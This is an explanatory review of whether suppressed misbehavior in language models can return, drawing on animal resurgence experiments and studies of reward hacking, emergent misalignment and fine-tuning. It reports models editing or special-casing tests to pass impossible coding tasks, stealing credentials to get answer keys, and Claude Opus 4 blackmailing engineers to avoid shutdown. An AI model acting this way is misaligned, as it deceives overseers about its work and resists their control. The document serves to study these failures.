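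In the terms of the renewal experiments, the models learned to misbehave in context A (programming tasks), stopped in context B (chat), and were tested in A or a similar context. The parallel is close but not exact. The 70% is the highest figure from several tests, and it measures the broader misbehavior that accompanied the cheating rather than the cheating that had earned the reward. The misbehavior also may never have stopped in agent tasks, which the safety training hardly covered, so the tests may not show it returning.

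*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom), one of two follow-ups in 2026, repeated the first part of the experiment with openly available models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but the cheating spread unevenly to other misbehavior. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of its answers on one test but disrupted a monitoring system in only 4% on another. An average over such tests depends heavily on which tests are included, just as the overall rate in the chat and agent example depends on the mix of the two.

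In the second follow-up, Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks in which they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which it never did before this training. But it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. A sign in the input that the model's work is being scored may therefore be enough to bring out such behavior, even if the model never learns its score.

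### How small the difference in input can be

Differences much smaller than those between chat and agent tasks can change how a model behaves. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and programming answers with security holes. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or otherwise at odds with what a decent assistant would say. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a piece of text in code. With the same system prompt and only 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%.

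A developer could cause such a jump by changing an application's output format, even if the model stayed the same. However, this experiment didn't show an established habit returning, because it never suppressed one. The model saw good and bad examples together and learned to behave differently on different inputs.

Dubiński and colleagues also ran the sequence that corresponds to renewal, training GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model still gave about ten times as many misaligned answers with the Python format as with plain questions, but the rate was only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. In earlier work, the same kind of model without the later training had given misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a programming task. So later chat training removed nearly all of the misaligned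 answers, including most of those tied to programming. The original GPT-4o, which never trained on insecure code, gave no misaligned answers with the Python format, so the format alone doesn't explain those that remained. The remaining effect is weak, and far smaller than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

The inputs that bring a behavior out can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original one. Some also did so when the prompt told them never to adopt any unexpected characters. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation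 Prompting Results* reports that even a meaningless prompt, if kept fixed during training, can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, and that varying the wording reduces this effect.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such quirks in released models. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many separate datasets, each of which targets one behavior and tends to have its own format and phrasing. The model can learn to associate the behavior with the format. Murray and colleagues found the effects of this in leading models from several companies, including models that rejected true facts when a question came in a particular form.

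There may also be a deeper reason why safe behavior carries over badly to new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, studied how quickly the right behavior changes as the task changes. They measured this with the Lipschitz constant:

Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖ over all pairs of different tasks

V₁ and V₂ describe two tasks, and f(V) is the best way to control the system for task V. A large constant means that two similar tasks can require very different behavior, so it is hard to infer the right behavior for one from the other. For a simple mathematical control problem, Slutzky and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the constant can be arbitrarily larger when the controller must also withstand disturbances. They then trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher on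 tasks ranging from flying a simulated quadcopter to managing customer records. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but copied the safe one considerably less well on new tasks. If this applies to cheating, a model could remain skilled at a job in unfamiliar situations but lose some of its restraint.

### When there was no old habit

A model can fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on without returning to a previously rewarded behavior. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs of one fictional scenario in which it faced a shutdown, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concludes that this behavior came mostly from pretraining rather than from an earlier reward. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict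 large amounts of existing text, which includes stories about machines that turn on people. Nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and that training didn't carry over well enough to agent tasks.

Neither resurgence nor renewal quite describes the blackmail, since no reward had established it, but the fixed-policy argument still applies. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues ran one model with the same weights and changed only the name of the AI in the input, using several names. The model misbehaved significantly more when the name was not Claude.

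Something similar may explain a result in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). Plaut tested open models on 144 simulated tasks with tools, such as freeing up space on a full disk without deleting important files. The models scored poorly on safety and tended to act at once instead of gathering information first. The four that Plaut went on to train had all had safety training from their developers, but safety training for chat mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and most of these requests were legitimate. The models may never have learned the caution that the tasks required.

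Training on chats can also suppress misbehavior in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which it advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. The chats involved no tools, but training on them reduced the rate of misbehavior in agent tests from 22% to about zero. Training on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the tests, and in which the model behaved well, had only reduced it to 15%. How far suppression spreads seems to depend on what the examples teach as well as on how much they look like the later tasks.

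### When users see old habits return

People who use these systems may well have seen old behaviors return in a model that was supposed to be fixed, but resurgence is a reasonable explanation only after several others have been ruled out.

Chance is the easiest to underestimate. If the true rate of a behavior is 1.95%, a batch of 100 requests contains no instances about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. Someone who sends 100 requests a week should therefore expect two or three weeks a year with at least five incidents even if nothing changes, so one bad week is weak evidence of a change. Running the same prompts many times and comparing the rates is more informative, because a probability can't be estimated well from a single answer.

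Sorting the requests by kind and comparing the rate within each kind can show whether the inputs have changed. In the example above, chat would still be at 1% and agent tasks at 20%. This comparison can mislead if the agent tasks have become harder, so a better test is to replay a saved set of old prompts in full, including the system prompt and settings. If they still produce the old rate, the requests have changed and the model probably hasn't.

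If the old prompts produce a new rate, something behind the interface has probably changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists many possible causes, including further training, compressed weights, a new system prompt, and faults in the machines that run the model. Providers often make such changes without notice. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents involving altered system prompts. That year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

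Chauvin and colleagues also devised a cheap test for such changes. It relies on prompts for which two possible first words, or pieces of words, are almost exactly tied. A model gives each candidate i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose two candidates are tied, far ahead of the rest, and a small change to the weights raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds move from 50:50 to about 50.2:49.8. At a temperature of 0.01, they move to 73:27, which a modest number of repeated queries can detect. If one candidate had been clearly ahead, the model would have given the same answer before and after, so the change would have gone unnoticed. To find suitable prompts, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those whose answers vary. They tried the method on 131 services, and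 for most of them the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

Someone who has only a model's old outputs can compare their style with that of new ones. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with features such as word count and the share of long words, and *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples from a service with samples from the model it is supposed to be running. The prompts should be the same in both samples, or a change in what people ask could look like a change in the model. None of these tests shows why a model changed or whether the change involves the old habit. To find out whether it does, one still has to measure the habit itself on the saved prompts.

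Suppose all of this turns up nothing, and the model still cheats more on the same question after a run of failures than after a run of successes. Then some trace of the failures must be reaching it, perhaps through the earlier conversation or through notes that the product stores between sessions. Such a model does receive feedback, which might affect its behavior.

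## Rewards and failures that a fixed model can read

A fixed model receives feedback if someone writes its results into the text it reads. Suppose the exam model answers all its questions in one long conversation, and a program adds "correct" or "incorrect" after each answer. The weights are still frozen, but by question 501 the context contains 500 graded answers, which can change the probability that the model copies a hint.

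Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write such a context as a growing list:

C_t = ((τ_1, r_1), (τ_2, r_2), ..., (τ_(t−1), r_(t−1)))

Here τ_1 is the model's first attempt and r_1 is the reward it earned. The list C_t continues in this way up to the attempt before the current one. A program turns each pair into text, and the model then produces output a with probability p(a | q, C_t), where q is the task. When a model's behavior improves as this list grows, researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning.

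The list supplies a stored history and a signal that reward has stopped. A system needs both, among other things, to show resurgence for the same reasons animals do. It is less clear whether models use the rewards in the list the way an animal uses food.

### The three phases in one conversation

The rat experiment can be adapted to a single long context. In the first phase, the model chooses action A, and the text after each choice reports a reward. In the second, A earns nothing and B earns the reward, until the model almost always chooses B. In the third, neither earns anything. Resurgence would be a rise in p(A | q, C_t) after B stops earning the reward.

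Resurgence is harder to measure in a model than in a rat, because a rat can stop pressing levers but a model usually has to produce some output. Suppose that at the end of the second phase the model chooses B 90% of the time, A 8% of the time, and N, a control action that has never earned a reward, 2% of the time. Several failures then reduce B to 50%. If A and N divide the rest in their old ratio of four to one, A rises to 40% and N to 10%. Both are five times as common as before, so the failures have had no special effect on A.

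This could still be resurgence under the choice account, in which the old behavior gains because the new one loses value, but only if A's lead over N comes from A's past rewards. The model might instead have preferred A from the start, or might be copying A because the context is full of examples of it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the first phase word for word and changing only the grades, so that A appears to have failed every time. If A returns just as strongly, its rewards were not the cause. The experiment would also need a conversation of the same length in which B keeps working, and the model would need an option to stop or ask for help.

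No published experiment appears to have put a language model through all three phases. Several have tested parts of the procedure.

### Do models learn from the rewards they read?

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories and told them only whether each answer was right. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy. When the researchers removed or inverted the rewards, nearly all the improvement disappeared. However, the method worked best when the context left out every failed attempt. The simplest version didn't learn effectively when the context included both successes and failures, all correctly labeled.

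A year later, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reported gains with failed attempts included in the context. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The context contained the model's earlier attempts, with a numerical score after each step. Within 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. The model also produced the scores, under a different prompt. Performance fell when the researchers set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context.

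Kwon and colleagues tested the role of reward more directly. Their models repeatedly attempted programming problems and simulated science experiments, with a history in context that included true, flipped, random or no rewards. All four versions did better than one without any history, and their learning curves were nearly the same. Even with flipped rewards, which labeled the best attempts as the worst, performance was closer to the true-reward version than to the version with no history.

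In a second experiment, every condition used the same five earlier attempts, so only the rewards differed. The experiment tested six models on 60 programming problems, for 360 model-problem pairs. Seeing the attempts with their true rewards improved performance in 147 pairs, but true rewards did better than both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those. Ties counted as showing no sensitivity to reward, so the test could have missed some small effects, but most of the improvement clearly did not come from the rewards.

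These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the most successful versions of the method that Monea and colleagues tested, a program used the rewards to choose which attempts the model would see. A model that only imitated its context would improve under that arrangement, because every example would be right. Inverting the rewards would fill the context with wrong answers and eliminate the gain, which is what happened in their tests.

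The results from Song and colleagues are harder to explain this way, since nothing filtered the attempts. Model size may be part of the reason. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and mid-range commercial ones, but none with more than 100 billion. The form of the reward may also matter. When they replaced numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success" in the science tasks, flipping the rewards did more harm, which suggests that the model understood the words better. Agents at work mostly get feedback in words, as error messages and test reports. A large current model could therefore respond to failure more strongly than these experiments suggest.

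### Repeating an old behavior because it is visible

The same study measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B, after reading ten earlier attempts at a programming problem, wrote a program with the same structure as one of them.

| What the model read | Answers that matched an earlier attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 16.3% |
| The problem and ten attempts, without rewards | 34.3% |
| The same, with true rewards | 30.5% |
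| The same, with every attempt marked as a failure | about 27% |
| The same, with true rewards and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| A written summary of what had gone wrong, without the attempts | about 12% |

The first row shows how often the model produced these programs without having seen them. Showing it the attempts more than doubled that rate, and marking them all as failures reversed less than half of the increase. The worst of the ten attempts appeared in 0.7% of answers when the model hadn't seen it, in 3.1% when it had, and in 2.5% when it had also seen its low score. The reward changed the rate in the direction one would expect from reinforcement learning, but much less than seeing the attempt did.

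If an old behavior, A, stays in the context after it stops earning rewards, the model may repeat it because it is visible. Even a record of failed attempts may leave A more likely than it would be in an empty conversation, so reported failure is a poor substitute for extinction. If the model returned to A for this reason after the replacement behavior, B, had failed, the relapse would look like resurgence.

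Timing can help tell them apart. Copying does not depend on B failing, so it should also appear while B still works, and it should happen even if A never earned a reward. Copying also seems to favor recent text, at least for good attempts. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end of the list, the model repeated it in 13.2% of answers instead of 3.0%. In a three-phase conversation, B's failures are the latest entries, and A's successes are far back. If recency works the same way there, copying would tend to keep the model on B.

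Old instructions can have a similar lingering effect. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes cases in which a user withdraws a requirement partway through a conversation but the model still follows it in later work. The paper calls this "behavioral relapse", though these cases involve no reward.

### When the rewarded rule changes without notice

Psychologists have long tested mental flexibility by changing a rule without telling the participant. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards by color, shape or number and hears only whether each match is right. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 120 people on a 64-round version. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. Each model saw its past choices and their outcomes in the prompt.

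Four of the five models scored higher than the people, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, matched them. A perseverative error is applying an earlier rule after it has changed. The same four models made more of these errors than other errors, while people made fewer. Because the rule changes without warning, even an ideal player will usually make one perseverative error per change. The four models' errors could therefore be mostly perseverative because they made few others, rather than because they were slow to drop old rules.

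Other models do not always adapt when rewards change. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers had fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. Centaur chose between two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds switched after 50 trials. In some runs, it kept choosing the option that had started out better until the end. The large version of Llama 3.1 without this fine-tuning adapted better.

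Neither study tests resurgence, because sticking with a rule that has just stopped working is a different error from going back to an older one. Epstein's pigeon first persisted with the center key and then returned to the right key, and only the return was resurgence. The reversal task has only two options and one reversal, so there is no older behavior to return to. The card test has three rules and several changes, but Li and colleagues counted errors from the previous rule together with errors from older rules.

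*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) comes closer. The agents scheduled meetings using three groups of calendar tools, here called A, B and C. The groups did the same job under different names, but only one worked at a time, and calls to the others returned only a failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. Each run then split into three copies. A worked again in the first, B kept working in the second, and C worked for the first time in the third. The whole history stayed in the context. Four models had 16 runs each, and a fifth, Claude Opus 4.8, had fewer.

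After B stopped working, the agents made more use of A when it worked again than of C, a new option, when that worked instead. MiMo-V2.5 sent 82% of its calls to A in the first case and 17% to C in the second, and GPT-5.5 sent 52% and 25%. The agents' history evidently mattered, but calls to A were succeeding again, so the return to A is reacquisition, or at least can't be separated from it.

The turns in which an agent never used the working group are more revealing. Ye sorted them by the group the agent used instead.

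| Model | The group that had just stopped working | A group that had worked earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 60% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 35% | 65% |

Many of these agents had never properly adopted B, so the last column shows less resurgence than it appears to. In one DeepSeek run, the agent settled on A at the start and kept calling it through both changes. When its calls failed, it took the meeting time from a time-zone tool. Ye therefore looked separately at runs in which B had received at least 80% of the calls in the five turns before it stopped working. In these runs, when C became the working group, 100% of DeepSeek's misdirected turns and 93% of Gemini's went to B. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had settled on B in only two runs each, too few to say much about them.

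So agents that had learned the replacement mostly kept using it after it failed, as one would expect if they copy recent text. The count could miss some returns to A, because a turn with calls to both A and B counted as B.

A small change would make this design a real test of resurgence: adding a branch in which B stops working and neither A nor C works. The agent knows A from its history but has never succeeded with C, so C can serve as the control. The existing branch already contains a brief version of that test, from B's first failure until the agent first tries C. In one DeepSeek run that Ye describes, the agent tried B, then A, then C within a single turn, which is the order resurgence predicts. However, this is only one run, and the agent had instructions to change groups whenever a tool failed.

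### A fallback learned in training

Those instructions told the agent to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch groups as soon as it failed. Ye measured the share of each agent's calls that went to the working group in each period after a change, then multiplied these shares to get a score from 0 to 1. The instructions raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but hardly helped the other two models tested with them. A clearer error message describing the tool as temporarily unavailable did not reliably stop GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek from calling the failed group.

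Training could teach a similar rule without any instructions. For example, a coding agent in reinforcement learning might often fail with a new method and then earn the reward by going back to an older one. Training would make that sequence more probable, and the final weights would contain a habit of trying the old method after the new one fails. After release, an error message in the context would be enough to trigger that habit.

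This learned fallback is probably the most plausible way for a fixed model to show something like resurgence. It doesn't require the model to learn from rewards during the session, for which the evidence is weakest. It also fits the context account of resurgence, in which the rat has finished learning before the test and responds to a change in its input. But if training directly rewarded the return to A, the fallback differs from the standard experiment, where the rat returns to the old lever without having earned food for going back.

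Removing the first two phases from the conversation would test whether the model falls back on A because of its weights or because of the rewards in the context. If it still turns to A after a few failures of B, the tendency comes from its weights and should be equally strong in every new conversation that contains the same failures.

Returning to an earlier behavior can also be the right response. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a test in which two hidden sets of rules alternate without notice. A player who has memorized each answer separately must relearn them one by one after a switch, but a player who realizes that the other set is back can restore all of that set's answers after one or two failures. An observer who didn't know about the hidden rules might think this sudden return of old behavior was a relapse.

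Some evidence suggests that failures build up an internal signal that a fallback could depend on. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but reducing it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was about as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in cheating, so a strong signal of failure doesn't by itself determine what the model does next.

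### Cheating when honest work cannot succeed

Coding tests that nobody can pass honestly resemble the third phase, because they guarantee that the good behavior fails. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered existing programming tasks so that at least one automatic check contradicted the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the checks alone, so they could pass only by cheating. Some models edited the checks, and others wrote code that recognized a particular check and returned the answer needed to pass it.

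In one set of these tasks, adapted from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. In another set, where two checks contradicted each other, it cheated 54% of the time. Rates have fallen in some newer models but remain substantial. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of a 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's models, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt against cheating, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

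Zhong and colleagues also varied the feedback. When models could submit again after learning which checks they had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. This is the closest their study comes to showing that failure itself leads to cheating. But a model with several submissions also has more chances to cheat, so the rise doesn't show that each failure made cheating more likely on the next attempt. The models also cheated more when the original, solvable version of a task was easy than when it was hard.

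Letting the model stop and flag the task for a human made a much larger difference. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory checks dropped from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A good part of the cheating therefore came from having to continue. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes the same danger, that persistence can turn into a search for loopholes once the legitimate route is exhausted. This danger is also a reason to include the option to stop in any test of resurgence.

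Newer experiments improve on parts of the design. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) had five models attempt impossible coding tasks under repeated failure, a threat of shutdown or no added pressure. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of failure from the effect of the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave more than 20,000 agents problems from ImpossibleBench and told each one that it could write "ABORT" and explain why.

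All of these tests begin at what would be the third phase, when honest work fails. The experimenters didn't first reward cheating and then suppress it while rewarding honest work. Some of the models may have had such a history in their developers' training, but the tests can't show whether they did. A model that has never been rewarded for cheating might still discover it as a solution to an impossible task. To count as resurgence, cheating would have to rise above its rate at the end of the second phase, and rise more than it does in a model that had the same honest training without the earlier rewards for cheating.

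### Clearing the context and saving memories

Clearing the context removes any in-context preference for A, along with the failures of B that prompted it. A learned fallback remains in the weights but is inactive until new failures appear in the text.

Partial clearing is more common in long conversations. A program may drop the oldest entries or replace them with a summary to save space. If it drops the first phase, the rewards for A are gone while the failures of B remain, so a later return to A can't be due to those rewards. A summary may also weaken copying. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the model that read only a summary of its past failures repeated the earlier attempts less often than a model that saw only the problem.

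Saved memories, whether raw records of past tasks or rules drawn from them, carry the history into new conversations. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in stored records spread to later tasks because agents tend to follow the examples they retrieve. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how rules can make this worse. A mistaken rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the agent saves a record of what it did, and a model later derives the same rule from that record. Deleting the rule doesn't stop this if the records made under it remain. A bad habit that a user has removed from an agent's notes may therefore return even though neither the weights nor the rewards have changed.

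To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records and writing new guidance for each task, then discarding that guidance afterward. They compared several designs on simulated science tasks using the Llama-4-Scout model. A basic agent succeeded 9.4% of the time, an agent that stored both records and rules 7.2%, and one with temporary guidance 30.6%. Across three benchmarks and three models, temporary guidance had the highest overall success rate, although it wasn't the best in every comparison.

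Their system also contains something that the choice account of resurgence requires, a running record of rewards outside the weights. A separate program uses it to choose among four ways of using past experience, such as imitating successes or warning against failures. It scores each way as follows:

score = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = s_i γ^(t_max − t_i)

The sums cover the past tasks that the system did that way. Here r_i is the reward on task i, s_i is how similar that task is to the current one, t_i is when it took place, t_max is the time of the latest task in the comparison, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of older results.

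If γ is 0.9 and all tasks are equally similar, a first way that earned 1 on four tasks and then 0 on two has a score of 0.59. A second way takes over, earns 1 on four tasks, and then starts to fail. Its score is 0.76 after one failure, 0.59 after two and 0.48 after three. The first way's score is still 0.59, because only new tries can change it. After the third failure, the program would go back to the first way, even though it failed the last two times it was tried.

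This calculation leaves out a bonus that the real program gives to rarely used options, which could lead the program to try something else first. It still shows how an old choice can return because its replacement has lost value, much as in the choice account. A neglected option keeps its old score here, unlike in the earlier lever example, which used running averages. The language model plays no part in that decision, so testing the model alone would not reveal this effect.

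## Training a model further after a behavior has been suppressed

A model's weights stay frozen only until someone trains it again. Developers do this to add a skill or adapt a model to a customer's work, and anyone who downloads an open model can do it too. Suppose the exam model first learned to copy hints and then learned to work out its answers. If a hospital now trains it on medical notes, which contain no exam questions or hints, will it go back to copying?

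The three phases of the rat experiment correspond here to three stages of training. The first stage trains the target behavior, and the second suppresses it and trains the replacement. After the third, the developers freeze the weights again and measure how often the target behavior appears. Which animal effect this resembles depends on the training data used in the third stage.

| Material in the third stage | Closest animal parallel |
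|---|---|
| More examples of the target behavior | Reacquisition |
| More examples of the replacement behavior | Continued treatment |
| Unrelated material that trains neither | Resurgence |

Even the last of these parallels is loose. In the third phase, the rat presses the new lever and gets nothing. The exam model answers no exam questions while it trains on medical notes, so the training stops supporting the behavior of working out answers but never makes it fail.

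### Why unrelated training can change an old behavior

Training moves the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how much the model's error on the new material, called the loss L, would grow if each weight rose slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient, ∇L, and the program moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Let s be the logarithm of the probability that the model shows the target behavior on some input. One step then changes s by about:

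Δs ≈ −η (∇s · ∇L)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ∇s lists how much s would grow if each weight rose slightly. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Further training can make an old behavior more or less common because the behavior shares weights with the new task. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a 5% chance of copying a hint, and that s, the log-odds of copying, has the gradient ∇s = (2, 1). If the loss on the new material has the gradient (−1, 0.5), its inner product with ∇s is −1.5, so one training step raises s by 0.15 and copying increases to about 5.8%. If the loss gradient is (1, −0.5), s falls by 0.15 and copying drops to about 4.3%. If it is (−1, 2), the inner product is zero and the rate of copying stays the same.

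The choice account of resurgence predicts that, in the simplified lever example, the old lever's share of value rises after a session without food, whatever else the rat learns that day. Ordinary model training has no counterpart to this because it keeps no dated record of rewards. The effect of a third stage of training therefore depends on what that stage contains.

The inner product predicts part of what happens. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 examples of refusing harmful requests, until it answered none of the harmful requests in a test set. They then trained it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. When they picked the examples at random, the model answered 83.0% of the harmful requests. When they picked the examples whose gradients conflicted least with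 safety, it answered 54.2%, so most of the damage remained. When they ranked the examples a second way and used a model trained on about 10,000 refusals, the low-conflict examples did slightly more damage than random ones.

The third stage trained the model on Alpaca, a harmless dataset in which every example shows a model doing what the user asked and none shows a refusal. If the target behavior is complying with harmful requests, this stage trained something close to it, so the apparent relapse is partly reacquisition.

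The formula is also only a first approximation, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, worked out what can happen when the inner product starts near zero. They write the path of the weights as:

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t² / 2)(∇g) g + ...

θ* is the starting set of weights, θ(t) is the set after training for a time t, and g is the gradient of the new loss at the start. The first term is the straight path that the simple formula assumes. The second describes how the path bends, and it can carry the weights into directions that matter for safety even if the straight path avoids them. Safety loss grows with the square of the distance moved in those directions. If the overlap exists from the start, the distance grows with t and the loss with t², so training for twice as long does four times the damage. If only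 the bend produces it, the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, and twice as long means sixteen times the damage. Springer and colleagues proved this under stated conditions but did not measure the bend in real models, because the computation was too expensive.

The proof assumes that the starting model is already optimal at the safe behavior. At an optimum, the first-order change in the average safety score is zero, and the next term can only lower it. A model whose bad behavior has been thoroughly suppressed is in a similar position. If it cheats 2% of the time, it can improve by at most two points but can get worse by 98, so many disturbances will make the habit seem to return, even if the model retains nothing of it. The probability taken from honest answers could go to any other output, including wrong answers the model was never trained to give. Evidence for resurgence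 would have to show that the old behavior gains more probability than those untrained wrong answers do.

### Losing a behavior before losing what supports it

An old behavior can return easily only if part of it survives suppression. Researchers can look for what survives directly in a model. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

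Each sequence in the language starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. In the main version, any of six pairs can replace a given symbol at each level, and these pairs work like synonyms. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next token in these sequences.

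The researchers then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules, with no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones. At the start, half of the expansions in the network's own output used a deleted rule. This share fell to near zero at every level, beginning with the rules that produce the visible tokens and ending with those at the top. The time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, the top level should take about five times as long as the bottom one. Higher rules correlate more weakly with the next token, so the first training steps affect them less. Luo and colleagues could fully justify this explanation only for the bottom level.

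One test of whether the network could still interpret the deleted rules compared its internal activity on a sequence with its activity on the same sequence after one pair was swapped for a deleted synonym. The activity remained nearly identical long after the network had stopped producing deleted rules, and it began to differ only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network could also correctly predict how a text full of deleted rules should continue under the remaining rules.

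Changing the learning rate showed that two different processes were at work. The time needed to suppress the behavior was proportional to 1/η, while the time needed to lose the representations, the internal activity that supports it, was proportional to 1/η². The optimizer in these experiments, Adam, moves each weight by roughly η per step. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their direction is random, much of the movement cancels and the distance is about η√t. Solving for the time needed to travel a distance d gives:

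t = d / η for steady movement

t = (d / η)² for random movement

Suppression comes from a consistent push by the training data, while the later loss of representations comes from accumulated noise, so cutting the learning rate to a third makes suppression take three times as long and the loss nine times as long. In another test, the researchers removed the push on any token that was already very improbable. The suppressed behavior then leveled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed just as before.

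A low learning rate is the cautious choice, but it is a problem for developers who want to remove a habit permanently, because it lengthens the period in which the habit is invisible but its basis is intact. A penalty that held the weights near their pretrained values had a similar effect. It left suppression unchanged, and when it was strong enough, the representations of the deleted rules remained throughout the run.

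During that period, relearning is usually quick. Luo and colleagues put all the rules back into the training data and counted the steps until the network used the deleted ones nearly as often as before. The network relearned the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. The longer the suppression had lasted, the longer relearning took, and once the representations were gone, only the top level was still faster to relearn than to learn from scratch. The bottom level was always slower to relearn, because training had to undo the suppression first. These results come from a single run, but they resemble what Bouton describes in animals, where reacquisition is often fast and can be slow after long extinction.

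The same separation appeared in ordinary language. A network with 34 million weights was trained on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training, but its ability to tell a meaningful French sentence from the same words in scrambled order declined only later. When French returned to the training data after 100 steps, the network recovered almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training as a network that had only ever seen English. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which have much less in common. In two commercial-style coding models trained to drop certain formatting habits, the separation appeared only in some cases.

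None of this shows an old behavior returning by itself. Training on the remaining rules never stopped, so there was no third stage except in the relearning test. Prompting with the old material didn't bring the behavior back either. When the network continued a text half made up of deleted rules, it wrote the rest almost entirely with permitted rules.

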